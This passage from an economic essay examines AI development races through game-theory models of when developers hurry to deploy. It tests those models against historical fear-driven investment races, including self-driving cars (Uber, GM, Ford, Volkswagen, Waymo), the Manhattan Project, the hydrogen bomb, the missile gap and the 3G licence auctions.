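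Tan expects visibility into rivals' progress to help early in a race and hurt near its end. A leader has no need to hurry if it can see that its rival is years from deploying AGI. But a developer that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unfinished system to avoid coming second.

In Gan's model, each laboratory sets its speed once and cannot react, so seeing a rival's progress would not change anything. Nobody can punish a laboratory for breaking a voluntary pledge to slow down, so such pledges also fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold each other to a slower pace by threatening to race. Their assumption that firms can react seems closer to how AI companies behave, since those companies revise their plans every few months.

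### If one developer is more dangerous than another

Tan's cancellation requires the chance of disaster to be the same whoever leads. People with the "better us than them" motive do not share this assumption, because they believe their own laboratory is safer. The cancellation does not require the developers to fear a disaster equally, because each one's own loss appears in both of its payoffs.

Tan calls the effect of this belief the "saviour premium". If a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability *p* and its rival's with a lower probability *r*, leading is worth an extra *D*(*p* − *r*) to it. If the follower gets nothing, leading beats following once the prize exceeds

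[*I* − *D*(*p* − *r*)] / *p*

| Rival's chance of a safe system, if one's own is 80% | Threshold if *D* is 200 | Threshold if *D* is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | below 0 |
| 78% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 85% | 25 | 37.5 |

A developer that thinks its rival is five percentage points less safe would deploy first even with no prize to win. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out of the decision, so the developers who worry most about it have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan concludes that a smaller accident, which many people hope would serve as a warning, could speed up the race by making each developer more afraid of what its rival might do.

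But two developers cannot each be safer than the other. The last row shows that a developer that recognised its rival was safer would have a reason to wait, and that this reason would grow with the severity of the disaster. A trusted outside comparison of their safety could therefore slow at least one of them. The premium also depends on the rival going ahead, because if the rival would hold back, a developer that deploys creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, however careful it is.

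Two racing developers may also be more dangerous than one. Tan's race ends with a single system, and Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared loss is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, though they say this assumption could change their result. In their example, accelerating to keep up with a rival that has already accelerated is worth 20. If the second programme added more than 20 to each country's expected loss from a disaster, a country should hold back even though its rival is racing.

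## Self-driving cars: what firms did as the threat rose and fell

The race to AGI is unfinished, but the smaller race to build self-driving cars already shows how firms invested as the threat from rivals rose and fell. In the mid-2010s, Uber and several large carmakers feared that Google or another technology company would launch driverless taxis (robotaxis) and take their customers. They spent billions of dollars developing their own self-driving cars, and most later gave up. Comparing their spending with how threatening their rivals looked at the time gives a rough test of whether they were hedging.

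### What a hedger should do

In the earlier example of two firms with an existing business, a firm with no other protection should build AI once the chance that its rival will do so, *q*, exceeds 25%. Suppose the firm can instead wait and, if the rival succeeds, buy a licence for equally good technology. It would then earn the 80 that each firm earns before costs when both have AI, minus the licence fee.

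| Licence fee | The firm should build its own AI if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 30 | never worth building |

A fee of 60 leaves the firm with 20, which is no better than having no AI. A fee of 30 equals the cost of building, but the firm pays it only if the rival succeeds, so the firm gains nothing by building in advance.

A hedger's spending should therefore rise when its rivals look more likely to succeed and fall when other protection gets cheaper. Its own sales forecasts should matter less, because a programme that never makes money can still limit the company's losses if a rival succeeds. A company investing for a return would quit once the revenue looked too small or too distant, and one hoping to shut its rivals out would quit once it could no longer come first.

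If the technology disappoints everyone, both the threat from rivals and the expected revenue shrink, so a company with any of these motives would cut its spending. The motives are easier to tell apart when a rival is succeeding while the company's own programme is struggling, as happened to General Motors (GM) in 2024.

### Uber aims for a tie

Uber began its self-driving programme in 2015 with 40 researchers in Pittsburgh and had about 1,000 people working on it by 2019, according to VentureBeat. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, explained why in an August 2016 interview, *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars* (Carson). If a competitor came first and offered cheaper or better rides, he said, "then Uber is no longer a thing". He thought Uber was behind and had to be at least "tied for first".

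A tie is enough for a company that invests to avoid falling behind its rivals, though it is little use to one that wants to keep them out. Kalanick was describing the value of catching up from the two-firm example.

Uber also had reasons unrelated to rivals for building self-driving cars. *Who Will Build the Next Great Car Company?* (Griffith, 2016) put drivers' share of Uber's income at about 75%, so replacing them could have saved Uber a lot of money. The company also bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up, to enter the freight business, where it had no customers to lose.

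Uber's programme cost $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, according to Carrier Management (2019). These sums include some other projects, such as flying cars. Spending rose 19% in 2018 even though one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March and Uber stopped testing on public roads for months.

Before selling shares to the public in 2019, Uber warned investors that it expected some competitors to put self-driving cars into large-scale commercial use first, and that those competitors could then charge much less for rides. Lawyers draft such warnings to cover a wide range of risks, so the wording alone is weak evidence. Still, Uber had been raising its spending on self-driving cars while expecting some rivals to get there first, which fits hedging better than preemption.

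### GM's purchase and the deals that followed

Carmakers took longer to worry. Griffith reports that in 2012 Ford's leaders still saw self-driving cars as a frivolous Silicon Valley project. By 2016, one car executive was afraid of being "iPod-ed like the music industry", while another feared overpaying, as in the merger of AOL and Time Warner.

GM moved early. At a motor show in November 2015, its president heard the co-founder of Lyft, Uber's competitor, predict the end of car ownership, and then agreed to invest $500 million in Lyft. In March 2016, GM paid $1 billion for Cruise, a self-driving start-up with about 40 employees.

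According to Griffith, technology companies and carmakers had been considering deals with one another for months, and GM's purchase ended their hesitation. In May alone, Toyota formed a partnership with Uber, Volkswagen invested $300 million in the ride-hailing company Gett, and Apple invested $1 billion in Didi, China's equivalent of Uber. Google agreed to install its technology in 100 Fiat Chrysler minivans.

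This looks like the end of a joint delay in Weeds's model, where the other firms start once one does. But it could also be herding. Brian Johnson, an analyst at Barclays, noticed that carmakers seemed almost eager "to show they're not dinosaurs", which is a reason to announce a deal even if it offers no protection. GM's willingness to pay $1 billion may also have persuaded other companies that the technology was worth more than they had thought.

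Three of the four May deals were with ride-hailing companies. They protected the buyers against the risk that people would give up their own cars, whether the ride-hailing cars had human drivers or drove themselves. They were fairly small, and most were partnerships or minority stakes, as one would expect from companies that wanted some protection without paying for a full programme.

Larger commitments came later. In 2017 Ford expected to have robotaxis on the market by 2021, and it put $1 billion into the start-up Argo AI. Volkswagen joined in 2019, contributing $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, together worth $2.6 billion according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. It also bought $500 million of Argo shares from Ford.

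A firm can also hedge by buying shares in the leading rival, but those shares are expensive when everyone fears that rival. In 2018, Volkswagen had reportedly considered paying $13.7 billion for 10% of Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. That was more than four times the cost of its stake in Argo. It would have been a poor investment, because the price valued Waymo at $137 billion, more than investors thought it was worth eight years later.

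### Uber and Ford leave as the threat recedes

Waymo's valuation roughly indicates how likely investors thought it was to succeed, but it also reflects interest rates and overall market sentiment. The 2018 figure comes from a deal that never happened.

| Date | Value of Waymo, $ billion | What other companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 137 | Uber raised its spending to $457 million |
| May 2020 | 31 | Uber gave up its unit seven months later |
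| November 2024 | 45 | GM stopped funding Cruise a month later |
| February 2026 | 126 | GM extended its plans for self-driving private cars in October |

Uber's exit fits the prediction. By 2020, its self-driving unit was using up about $500 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). That December, Uber agreed to hand the unit to the start-up Aurora and invest $400 million in the company. In return, Uber got 26% of Aurora, a seat on its board and a guarantee that its self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reported that the deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier.

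Uber had replaced its own programme with protection that cost less than a year of spending on that programme, but the protection was weak. Aurora planned to work on trucks before taxis, and if Waymo won the taxi market, shares in a losing competitor would hardly make up for Uber's lost business. Aurora's market value also fell from $10 billion at the time of the deal to $2.5 billion in October 2022, though some fall was to be expected, because insurance is worth less when the danger recedes.

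Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick in 2017, later gave four reasons for the sale in Stratechery's *An Interview with Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi About Aggregation and Autonomy*. The pandemic had doubled Uber's annual losses from $2 billion to $4 billion, making capital scarce. Hardware was not Uber's strength. The fatal crash was a factor, though not the main one. And companies such as Waymo did not want to put their cars on a competitor's network.

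If Khosrowshahi is right about potential partners, Uber's own programme was making partnerships, its other protection, harder to secure. Closing the programme saved Uber $500 million a year and, on his view, also made it a more acceptable partner. This is a flattering account of a decision made in a crisis, and Waymo had another reason to distrust Uber, which it had earlier sued. But the two companies did later become partners.

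Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. According to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022), Ford recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its investment and said that Argo had been unable to find other investors. Ford's finance chief expected a return to take more than five years. Reuters estimated that carmakers and their suppliers had by then spent about $100 billion on self-driving technology worldwide. *The automaker path to autonomous cars has changed* (Axios, 2022) cites a lower estimate from the consultancy AlixPartners that investors had spent $75 billion on the technology since 2010.

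A long wait for revenue is a reason for a company seeking returns to quit. But Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, also said that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves", which is a reason to quit for a company hedging against rivals. It is impossible to tell from the closure which reason mattered more. Shares in companies developing self-driving cars had dropped by around 80% that year, so competitors looked less dangerous at the same time as Ford's own prospects looked worse.

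Volkswagen withdrew only partially. That same month, it announced a €2.4 billion deal with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, and it kept its plan for a self-driving service in Hamburg, using another partner's technology.

Changes of leadership may also have mattered. The chief executives who agreed the Argo partnership had left Ford and Volkswagen by the time Argo shut down, and Kalanick had left Uber. A new chief executive may judge the threat differently or find it easier to abandon a predecessor's project.

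### GM leaves while Waymo grows

GM kept going after Ford quit. The day before the Argo announcement, Cruise's chief executive told GM's investors that the companies with the best product were pulling ahead. GM was then losing about $2 billion a year on Cruise. In 2023 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which dragged her 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, regulators accused the company of withholding information, and nearly all of its top managers left. GM kept promising to bring the service back until December 2024, when the automaker suddenly stopped funding it. By then GM, which was worth about $57 billion, had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

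Waymo, meanwhile, was providing more than 150,000 rides a week and had just raised money at a valuation of $45 billion, according to *GM Pulls the Plug on Cruise* (Harrison, 2024). If GM had been hedging against Waymo's success, it had more reason to continue than in 2022.

Cost partly explains why GM quit Cruise. Barra cited the "time and expense" of expanding the service, according to *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (Mathews, 2024). But Cruise's losses were already falling, from $3.5 billion in 2023 (according to Harrison) to $1.3 billion in 2024 (according to Mathews), although a full relaunch would have raised costs again.

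The accident cannot be the whole explanation either, since GM carried on for more than a year after it. But it may have weakened the case for continuing by making Cruise less likely to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that GM must spend another $5 billion on Cruise, and that a successful Waymo would cost GM $20 billion in lost car sales unless Cruise also worked. If Waymo has a 30% chance of success and Cruise has a 90% chance, the protection is worth $5.4 billion, and GM should continue. If Waymo's chance doubles to 60% but Cruise's falls to 35%, the protection is worth only $4.2 billion, and GM should stop.

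A firm that invests as a hedge can therefore quit while the threat is growing. But with enough adjustable figures, hedging can explain almost any decision, so GM's statements and actions around its exit are more useful evidence.

Barra also blamed growing competition, which is an odd reason to drop a hedge against competition. It makes more sense if GM had wanted to lead a new market and concluded that it couldn't. In the races that Harris and Vickers modelled, a firm that falls too far behind also gives up. Barra's explanation and the $50 billion forecast suggest that GM ran Cruise mainly for a return, or to get ahead of others, and only partly as protection.

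GM kept the part of the work closest to its existing business, bringing Cruise's engineers in-house to develop self-driving features for the cars it sells to the public. A robotaxi service hurts a carmaker only if people give up their own cars, and 150,000 rides a week were far too few to cause that. A rival's car that could drive itself would threaten GM's sales more directly. The change of plan is consistent with a cheaper hedge aimed at that threat, though the chance to charge customers for the features could also explain it.

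Apple's withdrawal is less informative because Apple had no car business to protect when it abandoned its car project in early 2024. But Kalanick had worried about Apple and other technology giants in 2016, so some of what other companies spent was to guard against a competitor that never launched a car.

### Where the companies stand in late 2026

Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February 2026, when it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. By October it was operating in 15 American cities and had borrowed $5 billion to expand, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Waymo is still a small business for Alphabet. The division that includes Waymo and several other ventures took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

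Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up 50% from a year earlier. But *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a rider in the third quarter.

Uber now relies on partners. Riders in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, and another company, Moove, maintains the cars. These two cities are a small part of Waymo's business. The Bloomberg fleet estimates in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars, of which about 500 are in Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, where Waymo has more than 900 cars, ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Other factors may have contributed, but Kalanick's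 fear no longer looks far-fetched.

Khosrowshahi expects robotaxi companies to need Uber because it can keep their cars busier. Uber takes about 20% of each fare, so a company that joins breaks even if its cars bring in 25% more in fares. Khosrowshahi acknowledges that this depends on there being several suppliers of self-driving cars. If Waymo were the only one, it could demand better terms or keep its cars off Uber's network, and Uber would have to spend much more to protect itself.

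After GM quit, Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, and it is now introducing them in the United States. Kalanick, Uber's former CEO, said in 2026 that Waymo was "obviously" ahead of Tesla (Electrek, *Former Uber CEO says Waymo 'obviously' ahead of Tesla in robotaxi race*).

GM plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road in some of its best-selling pickups and SUVs. The first model, an electric Cadillac, could allow this on highways as early as 2028, according to EconoTimes' *GM Plans Eyes-Off Driving* (2026). *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026) reports that GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, a co-founder of Aurora, expects the technology eventually to work for robotaxis too. GM has thus kept a real option to return to the robotaxi business it left. Khosrowshahi expects many other carmakers to license self-driving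 software from companies such as Waymo and the British start-up Wayve.

### When hedgers quit, and how AI differs

Uber, Ford, Volkswagen and GM all stopped paying for their own robotaxis, but they all kept doing some work on self-driving technology and kept some access to it. They moved to shares, partnerships or simpler features they could sell sooner. A company that still fears its rivals can therefore abandon an expensive hedge if it finds cheaper protection or stops believing its own programme will work.

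A company that is short of money may also cut its defensive investment, even if the threat is unchanged. Uber was in this position in 2020, when its losses doubled. The companies that stayed in the race included Alphabet and Amazon, which had no taxi or car business to defend but could afford years of losses. In this industry, a threat to a company's existing business was not enough to keep it in the race for long.

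Alphabet has a much stronger reason to keep spending on AI, because it has a search business to protect. Unlike Uber in 2020, it can fund this spending itself, with an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital spending that quarter was $51.4 billion, about half of what Reuters estimated the world's carmakers and suppliers had spent on self-driving technology in total up to 2022.

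AI also brings in revenue while companies are still developing it. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter, whereas Cruise earned very little for GM. Alphabet could cut its AI spending if it stopped fearing its rivals, but it would still want the data centres that its cloud customers pay for. A long wait for revenue helped persuade Ford to quit, but it is less likely to drive out the largest AI companies.

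Following late is probably also harder in AI than in self-driving cars. Waymo needs permits, depots and cars for each new city, so a carmaker can watch it expand and still have years to find a supplier. An AI company can offer a new model to customers around the world on the day it is ready, which leaves its rivals much less time to respond.

Most companies that fear being left behind, such as banks, can protect themselves by renting a model from one of several laboratories for far less than it would cost to train one. Google could rent one too, but its supplier might be the company trying to replace its search engine, and could raise the price or keep its best model for itself. Uber accepted a similar dependence on Waymo when it could no longer easily afford its own programme. Most of Waymo's cars still operate in cities where riders do not book them through Uber.

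## Nuclear weapons, missiles and mobile licences: earlier spending out of fear of a rival

Uber and Ford gave up their own robotaxis when their rivals began to look less dangerous. Governments that armed themselves against a rival have found it harder to stop, even after learning that the rival was far behind or hardly competing. Fear of another country started or sped up the American atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and missile programmes, and historians can now compare what officials feared with what their rivals were actually doing. In a commercial case from 2000, mobile phone companies paid huge sums for licences they were afraid to be without.

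### The German bomb

In August 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. American scientists' fears peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones and had acted on that knowledge, but he had no intelligence about their work.

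He was right about what they knew. But Germany decided against a full-scale effort that same month. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, gives three reasons. A bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Weapons factories needed the materials and workers. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. German officials also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed, so they saw little need for a bomb as protection.

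By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that the Allies could not rely on this conclusion while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. In February 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was searching captured German laboratories with the Alsos mission, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

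Groves's caution makes sense as insurance. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a hundred times as bad as wasting the rest of the project's budget, even a 1% chance of that monopoly was enough reason to continue. But agents who found no sign of a German bomb could never prove there wasn't one, so by this reasoning the project could hardly end before the Allies occupied Germany. Wellerstein points out that the uncertainty also suited Groves, who could use it to justify nearly anything.

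The table compares what American officials knew with what they spent. The monthly figures behind it come from a history of the US atomic programme, and Stan Norris posted them in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013)

| Period | State of knowledge | Average spending per month, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Britain comes to doubt that there is a serious German programme | 29 |
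| January–May 1944 | Groves does not accept the British conclusion | 74 |
| June–November 1944 | Stimson speaks of the race in the past tense | 83 |
| December 1944–April 1945 | Goudsmit has found no German bomb | 63 |
| May–August 1945 | Germany has surrendered | 54 |
| September–December 1945 | Japan has surrendered | 39 |
| 1946 | Peace | 23 |

About 80% of the project's spending up to August 1945 came after the British had reached their conclusion, and about 30% came after Goudsmit had reached his. Spending fell in 1945, but it would probably have fallen anyway because building work had peaked in early 1944.

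One reason to continue the Manhattan Project was that most of the money had already been spent. The United States had spent about $1.2 billion by the end of November 1944, and continuing until August 1945 cost another $530 million. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that nearly three-quarters of the spending up to the end of 1945 was on plant rather than operations. The whole war cost the country about $300 billion, or roughly $220 million a day, so in money alone, a bomb that shortened the war by three days would pay for the rest of the project.

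This can happen to any large project that begins as a hedge. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 120 if a rival is building one too, but only 40 if the rival is not. The owner would cancel it if guaranteed at the start that the rival had stopped. Once the owner has spent 70, it would finish the project even with that guarantee, because the remaining 30 buys something worth 40. The defensive share of the remaining budget has fallen from 100% to zero, although the owner began purely out of fear. A company with a half-built data centre could be in the same position.

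The bomb had also acquired other purposes. The United States was at war with Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project to deter Hitler. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at Christmas 1944, when it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb.

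Rotblat later described why other scientists who had feared Germany stayed on the project, and none of the reasons he gave concerned Germany. Most often they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but worried about their careers. Rotblat published this account forty years afterwards, and Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the story of his departure is more complicated than people usually tell it.

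Belfield argues that scientists' mistaken fear of a German bomb may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, but this is hard to establish. The war cost $220 million a day, so shortening it by eight days would have saved as much as the Manhattan Project had spent by August 1945. A government that knew the bomb would work might therefore have built it without any German threat. But nobody knew in 1942 that it would work, and fear of Germany was a strong reason to take the risk.

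### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials, who had overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb, had not expected a Soviet test until much later. They began to debate whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, even though its members thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They recommended looking urgently into producing more material for atomic bombs and wanted more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so their objection was not a call to disarm.

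Six of the eight members who signed wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the Super. They answered the argument that the Soviets might build it anyway by saying that an American programme would not deter them from trying. If the Soviets ever used a Super, they added, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. In the two-firm AI example, catching up with a rival was worth 60 before costs. Oppenheimer and the rest of the majority in effect put that value close to zero, because the United States already had a good enough hedge in its atomic bombs.

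The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and that atomic bombs would be an adequate response.

The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to President Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), records that the commission split three to two, with the majority opposed to building the Super at that time. Henry Smyth, one of the three, noted that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean, in the minority, wrote that renouncing the weapon would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He and Lewis Strauss wanted to first approach the Soviets secretly about arms control, then build the bomb if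 that failed and the military agreed.

Dean's plan resembles the choice in an assurance game, where a player holds back if the rival agrees to do the same and races otherwise. But he also thought a hydrogen bomb might deter the Soviets from starting a war, which would make it useful even if they never built one. The dispute was therefore partly about how much a hydrogen bomb would add to a large stock of atomic bombs, which better intelligence about Soviet plans would not have settled.

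Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. The bomb's supporters had won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. In fact, the United States knew nothing about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the Soviet Union tested a device in August 1953.

German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist with access to Russian archives, describes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* how the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision. American fears that the Soviets would try to build one were therefore correct. Soviet leaders also feared the Americans. They gave the order after receiving secret American designs from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, which they took as evidence that the United States might be making major advances.

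Truman's decision then made the Soviets hurry. Within four days, a committee in Moscow was discussing how to advance the work, and on 26 February the government ordered a one-megaton bomb to be ready by 1954, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. An American test in March 1954 convinced Soviet physicists that an efficient design existed, and by the end of April they had found its principle. An older article, *Research note*, observed that Soviet writers did not name Truman's decision as a stimulus. Goncharov's dates are better evidence, because those writers had little freedom to discuss secret decisions.

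The Soviets were not ahead, however. Their device of August 1953 released about 400 kilotons, and the United States had tested an ordinary atomic bomb of similar power the year before. The Soviets first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a type with almost no upper limit on its power, in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Fuchs's reports had not given them a large head start either. Soviet scientists worked on a design like the one he had described until early 1954, when they proved that it could not work.

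The United States could have waited for a Soviet test before starting an all-out effort. The first American test of a two-stage device came 33 months after Truman's decision. At the same speed, an effort that began in August 1953 would have succeeded in about May 1956, six months after the Soviets. With so many atomic bombs in reserve, the United States could probably have tolerated that delay. This calculation assumes the Soviets would have moved as fast without American tests to spur them on, which is doubtful, but it also relies on dates nobody could have known in 1950.

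American restraint would have been much less likely to stop the Soviets altogether. In July 1950, Soviet weapons designers considered whether a very large atomic bomb could replace the hydrogen bomb, much as Oppenheimer's committee had suggested for the United States, and decided that it could not. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues, more hopefully, that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Neither ever asked the other whether there was an alternative, though each had little to lose by asking, even if the answer was likely to be no.

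### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear weapon to America. The following month, a government panel warned of a "missile gap". By 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and expected them to have thousands later in the 1960s. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back.

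In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. The forecast of "several hundred" Soviet missiles was fifty times too high, even if it meant only 200.

Belfield takes these figures from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the research organisation RAND. Researchers there worked at all hours, and Ellsberg and another young analyst stayed out of the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. For Ellsberg, the new estimate cast doubt on the belief that the Soviets were preparing to conquer the world, because they could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test and had chosen not to.

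The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". This may have made his country look stronger, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build missiles. A company that exaggerates its progress to impress investors also risks frightening its rivals into spending more.

The American build-up continued after 1961, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Belfield estimates that fear of a gap brought the development and stockpiling of these missiles forward by about five years, from roughly the time the Soviets began their own build-up. By the time the American force was complete, it faced a large Soviet one. Fear of a gap that did not exist may have helped prompt the Soviet build-up, although the Soviets might have built missiles anyway.

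Similar mistakes were made about bombers and biological weapons. Between 1954 and 1957, the United States estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and it built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of the feared type in 1956 and never made more than 93, none of which could reach the American mainland. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for that reason it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had destroyed its weapons after President Nixon announced the end of the American programme in 1969.

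In most of these cases, people worked out what a rival could do and assumed it was doing it. Compton reasoned this way about Germany, as did the missile forecasters about the Soviet Union. Both were wrong because the rival had decided the weapon was not worth the effort. But the same reasoning gave the right answer about the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the United States, and the Soviets were in fact already trying. Knowing what a rival can do is therefore not enough to tell whether fear of it is justified.

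People who estimated the threat often also had a reason to prefer a high estimate. Compton wanted more support for his own project, and the Air Force stood to operate the new missiles. Their fears may have been sincere, as Wellerstein thinks Compton's were, but people in their position had little reason to look for evidence that the rival had stopped.

### The 3G licence auctions

In 2000, European governments sold licences for third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which would bring the internet to phones. The British auction ended that April and raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of the country's yearly output, according to Ken Binmore and Klemperer (2001), who led the academic team advising the government. That is roughly £380 per person. Germany raised more that summer, about €50 billion.

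Bidders knew their rivals would get 3G, because the governments were going to sell licences to somebody, but they had to guess how many customers would want it. An established operator could reasonably pay more for a licence than it expected to earn from 3G services. Suppose those services would bring it 1 billion in new profit, but without them it would lose 4 billion of the profit it makes from existing customers. The licence is then worth 5 billion to the operator, although any price above 1 billion would look like a loss if only the new profit were counted.

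In *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 Licence Auctions*, Jehiel and Moldovanu also treat a licence's value as depending on who will compete in the market afterwards, and they stress the difference between established operators and newcomers. They add that customers, who gain from more competition, have no say in the bidding.

An operator willing to pay 5 may pay less, because the price in such an auction rises only until the number of remaining bidders equals the number of licences. The last bidder to drop out therefore sets the price. If that bidder is a newcomer who values a licence at 3, the established operators pay about 3 each and keep the rest of the benefit. In Britain the last to drop out was NTL Mobile, which had no mobile network there to defend. The high British price therefore cannot have come only from established operators' fear of losing customers, since at least one newcomer also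 expected 3G to be very profitable.

Later that year, Switzerland sold its licences for about €20 per inhabitant, although a week before the auction analysts had expected €400 to €600. Only four bidders remained for the four licences. Swiss operators also had existing customers to protect, but with nobody bidding against them they paid very little to do so. Enthusiasm for 3G had also cooled by then, but not nearly enough to explain such a low price.

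There is little direct evidence of what the British bidders were thinking. *U.K. prices* (Gregson, 2000) reported during the auction that they seemed to be exceeding their budgets. *Rationalizing the UMTS Spectrum Bids* (2002) found that some did not bid as if they had a fixed value in mind. These bidders may have raised their estimates when they saw others bidding, which would be herding, or the value of a licence may have depended on which rivals were likely to win, as it would for a hedger. The paper found only weak evidence, and only for some of these explanations.

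Many commentators thought the winners had overpaid. When bidders are unsure what something is worth, the one who overestimates it most tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the *winner's curse*. *Pot of gold or winner's curse?* (Cable, Henley and Holland, 2002) tested for this with an event study of the British auction. An event study estimates how a company's shares normally move with the stock market, compares that prediction with what the shares did around the event, and treats the difference as investors' judgement of the news.

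Cable and colleagues used three statistical methods and found no systematic sign of a winner's curse. Some winners' shares rose on a given day while others' fell, and the same was true of the losers. As a group, the winners had no lasting fall in share price.

This is decent evidence that investors at the time did not think winning was a mistake. It is weaker evidence on whether the companies were hedging, because share prices react only to surprises. An operator with existing profits of 10 that buys the licence in the example for 3 ends up with 8, whereas without a licence it would have had 6. If investors had expected it to win at about that price, its shares would already reflect the 8 and would not move when the auction ended. Yet the company would still be 2 poorer than if nobody had introduced 3G. Early 2000 was also the middle of a technology boom, so investors may have been as wrong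 about demand as the bidders were.

Doubts about the licences grew quickly. Computerworld reported that Hutchison Whampoa pulled out of a winning group in Germany a few hours after the auction. Licence holders across Europe could not recover their fees, so they cut the spending they could still avoid. They delayed building their networks, and some gave their licences back or lost them.

In The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, the financial columnist Edward Chancellor compares the AI boom with these auctions. He writes that cloud companies that fail to invest risk losing business to those that do, just as mobile companies did before they "ended up massively overpaying". The event study gives little support for "massively", but the comparison of motives is reasonable. The comparison is weaker in two other ways. A mobile company that missed the auction might have had no way into 3G for years, while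 an AI company that pauses can usually buy chips again later. The licence fees also went to governments, which could spend the money on something else, whereas if AI companies build too many data centres, the labour and electricity that went into them can't be recovered.

### Which races people remember

Four cases cannot show how often fear of a rival is mistaken, especially when people remember them for being dramatic. Belfield chose the Manhattan Project and the missile gap as warnings against imaginary races. In the same essay, Belfield mentions the battleship race of the early 1900s as a possible example of governments judging their rivals correctly, and someone defending racing could start with that case.

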